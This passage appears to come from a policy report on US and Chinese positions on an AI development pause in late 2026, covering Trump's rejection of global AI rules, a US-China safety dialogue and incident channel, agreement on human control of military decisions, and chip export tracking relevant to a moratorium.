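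President Trump has firmly opposed a general halt. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, he rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. MIRI's draft treaty needs the United States and China to lead, so it has no prospect under his present policy.

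China's position is less clear. In September TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that President Xi used the Shenzhen summit to call for China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Neither statement shows whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

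In September, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

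Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, explains why agreements like these are easier to reach than a pause. In a pause, each country gives up an advantage while fearing that the other has secretly kept going. But a country benefits from keeping humans in charge of its own weapons, and from having a reliable way to prevent misunderstandings, whatever its rival does. He recommends both measures, but neither limits what a country may train, so neither would reduce the number of experiments.

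On 16 November the American government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By the end of November, lawmakers were negotiating a bill to require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips after their sale abroad. The lawmakers want to keep America ahead of China, not to stop anyone from training AI, but a moratorium would need the same kind of records.
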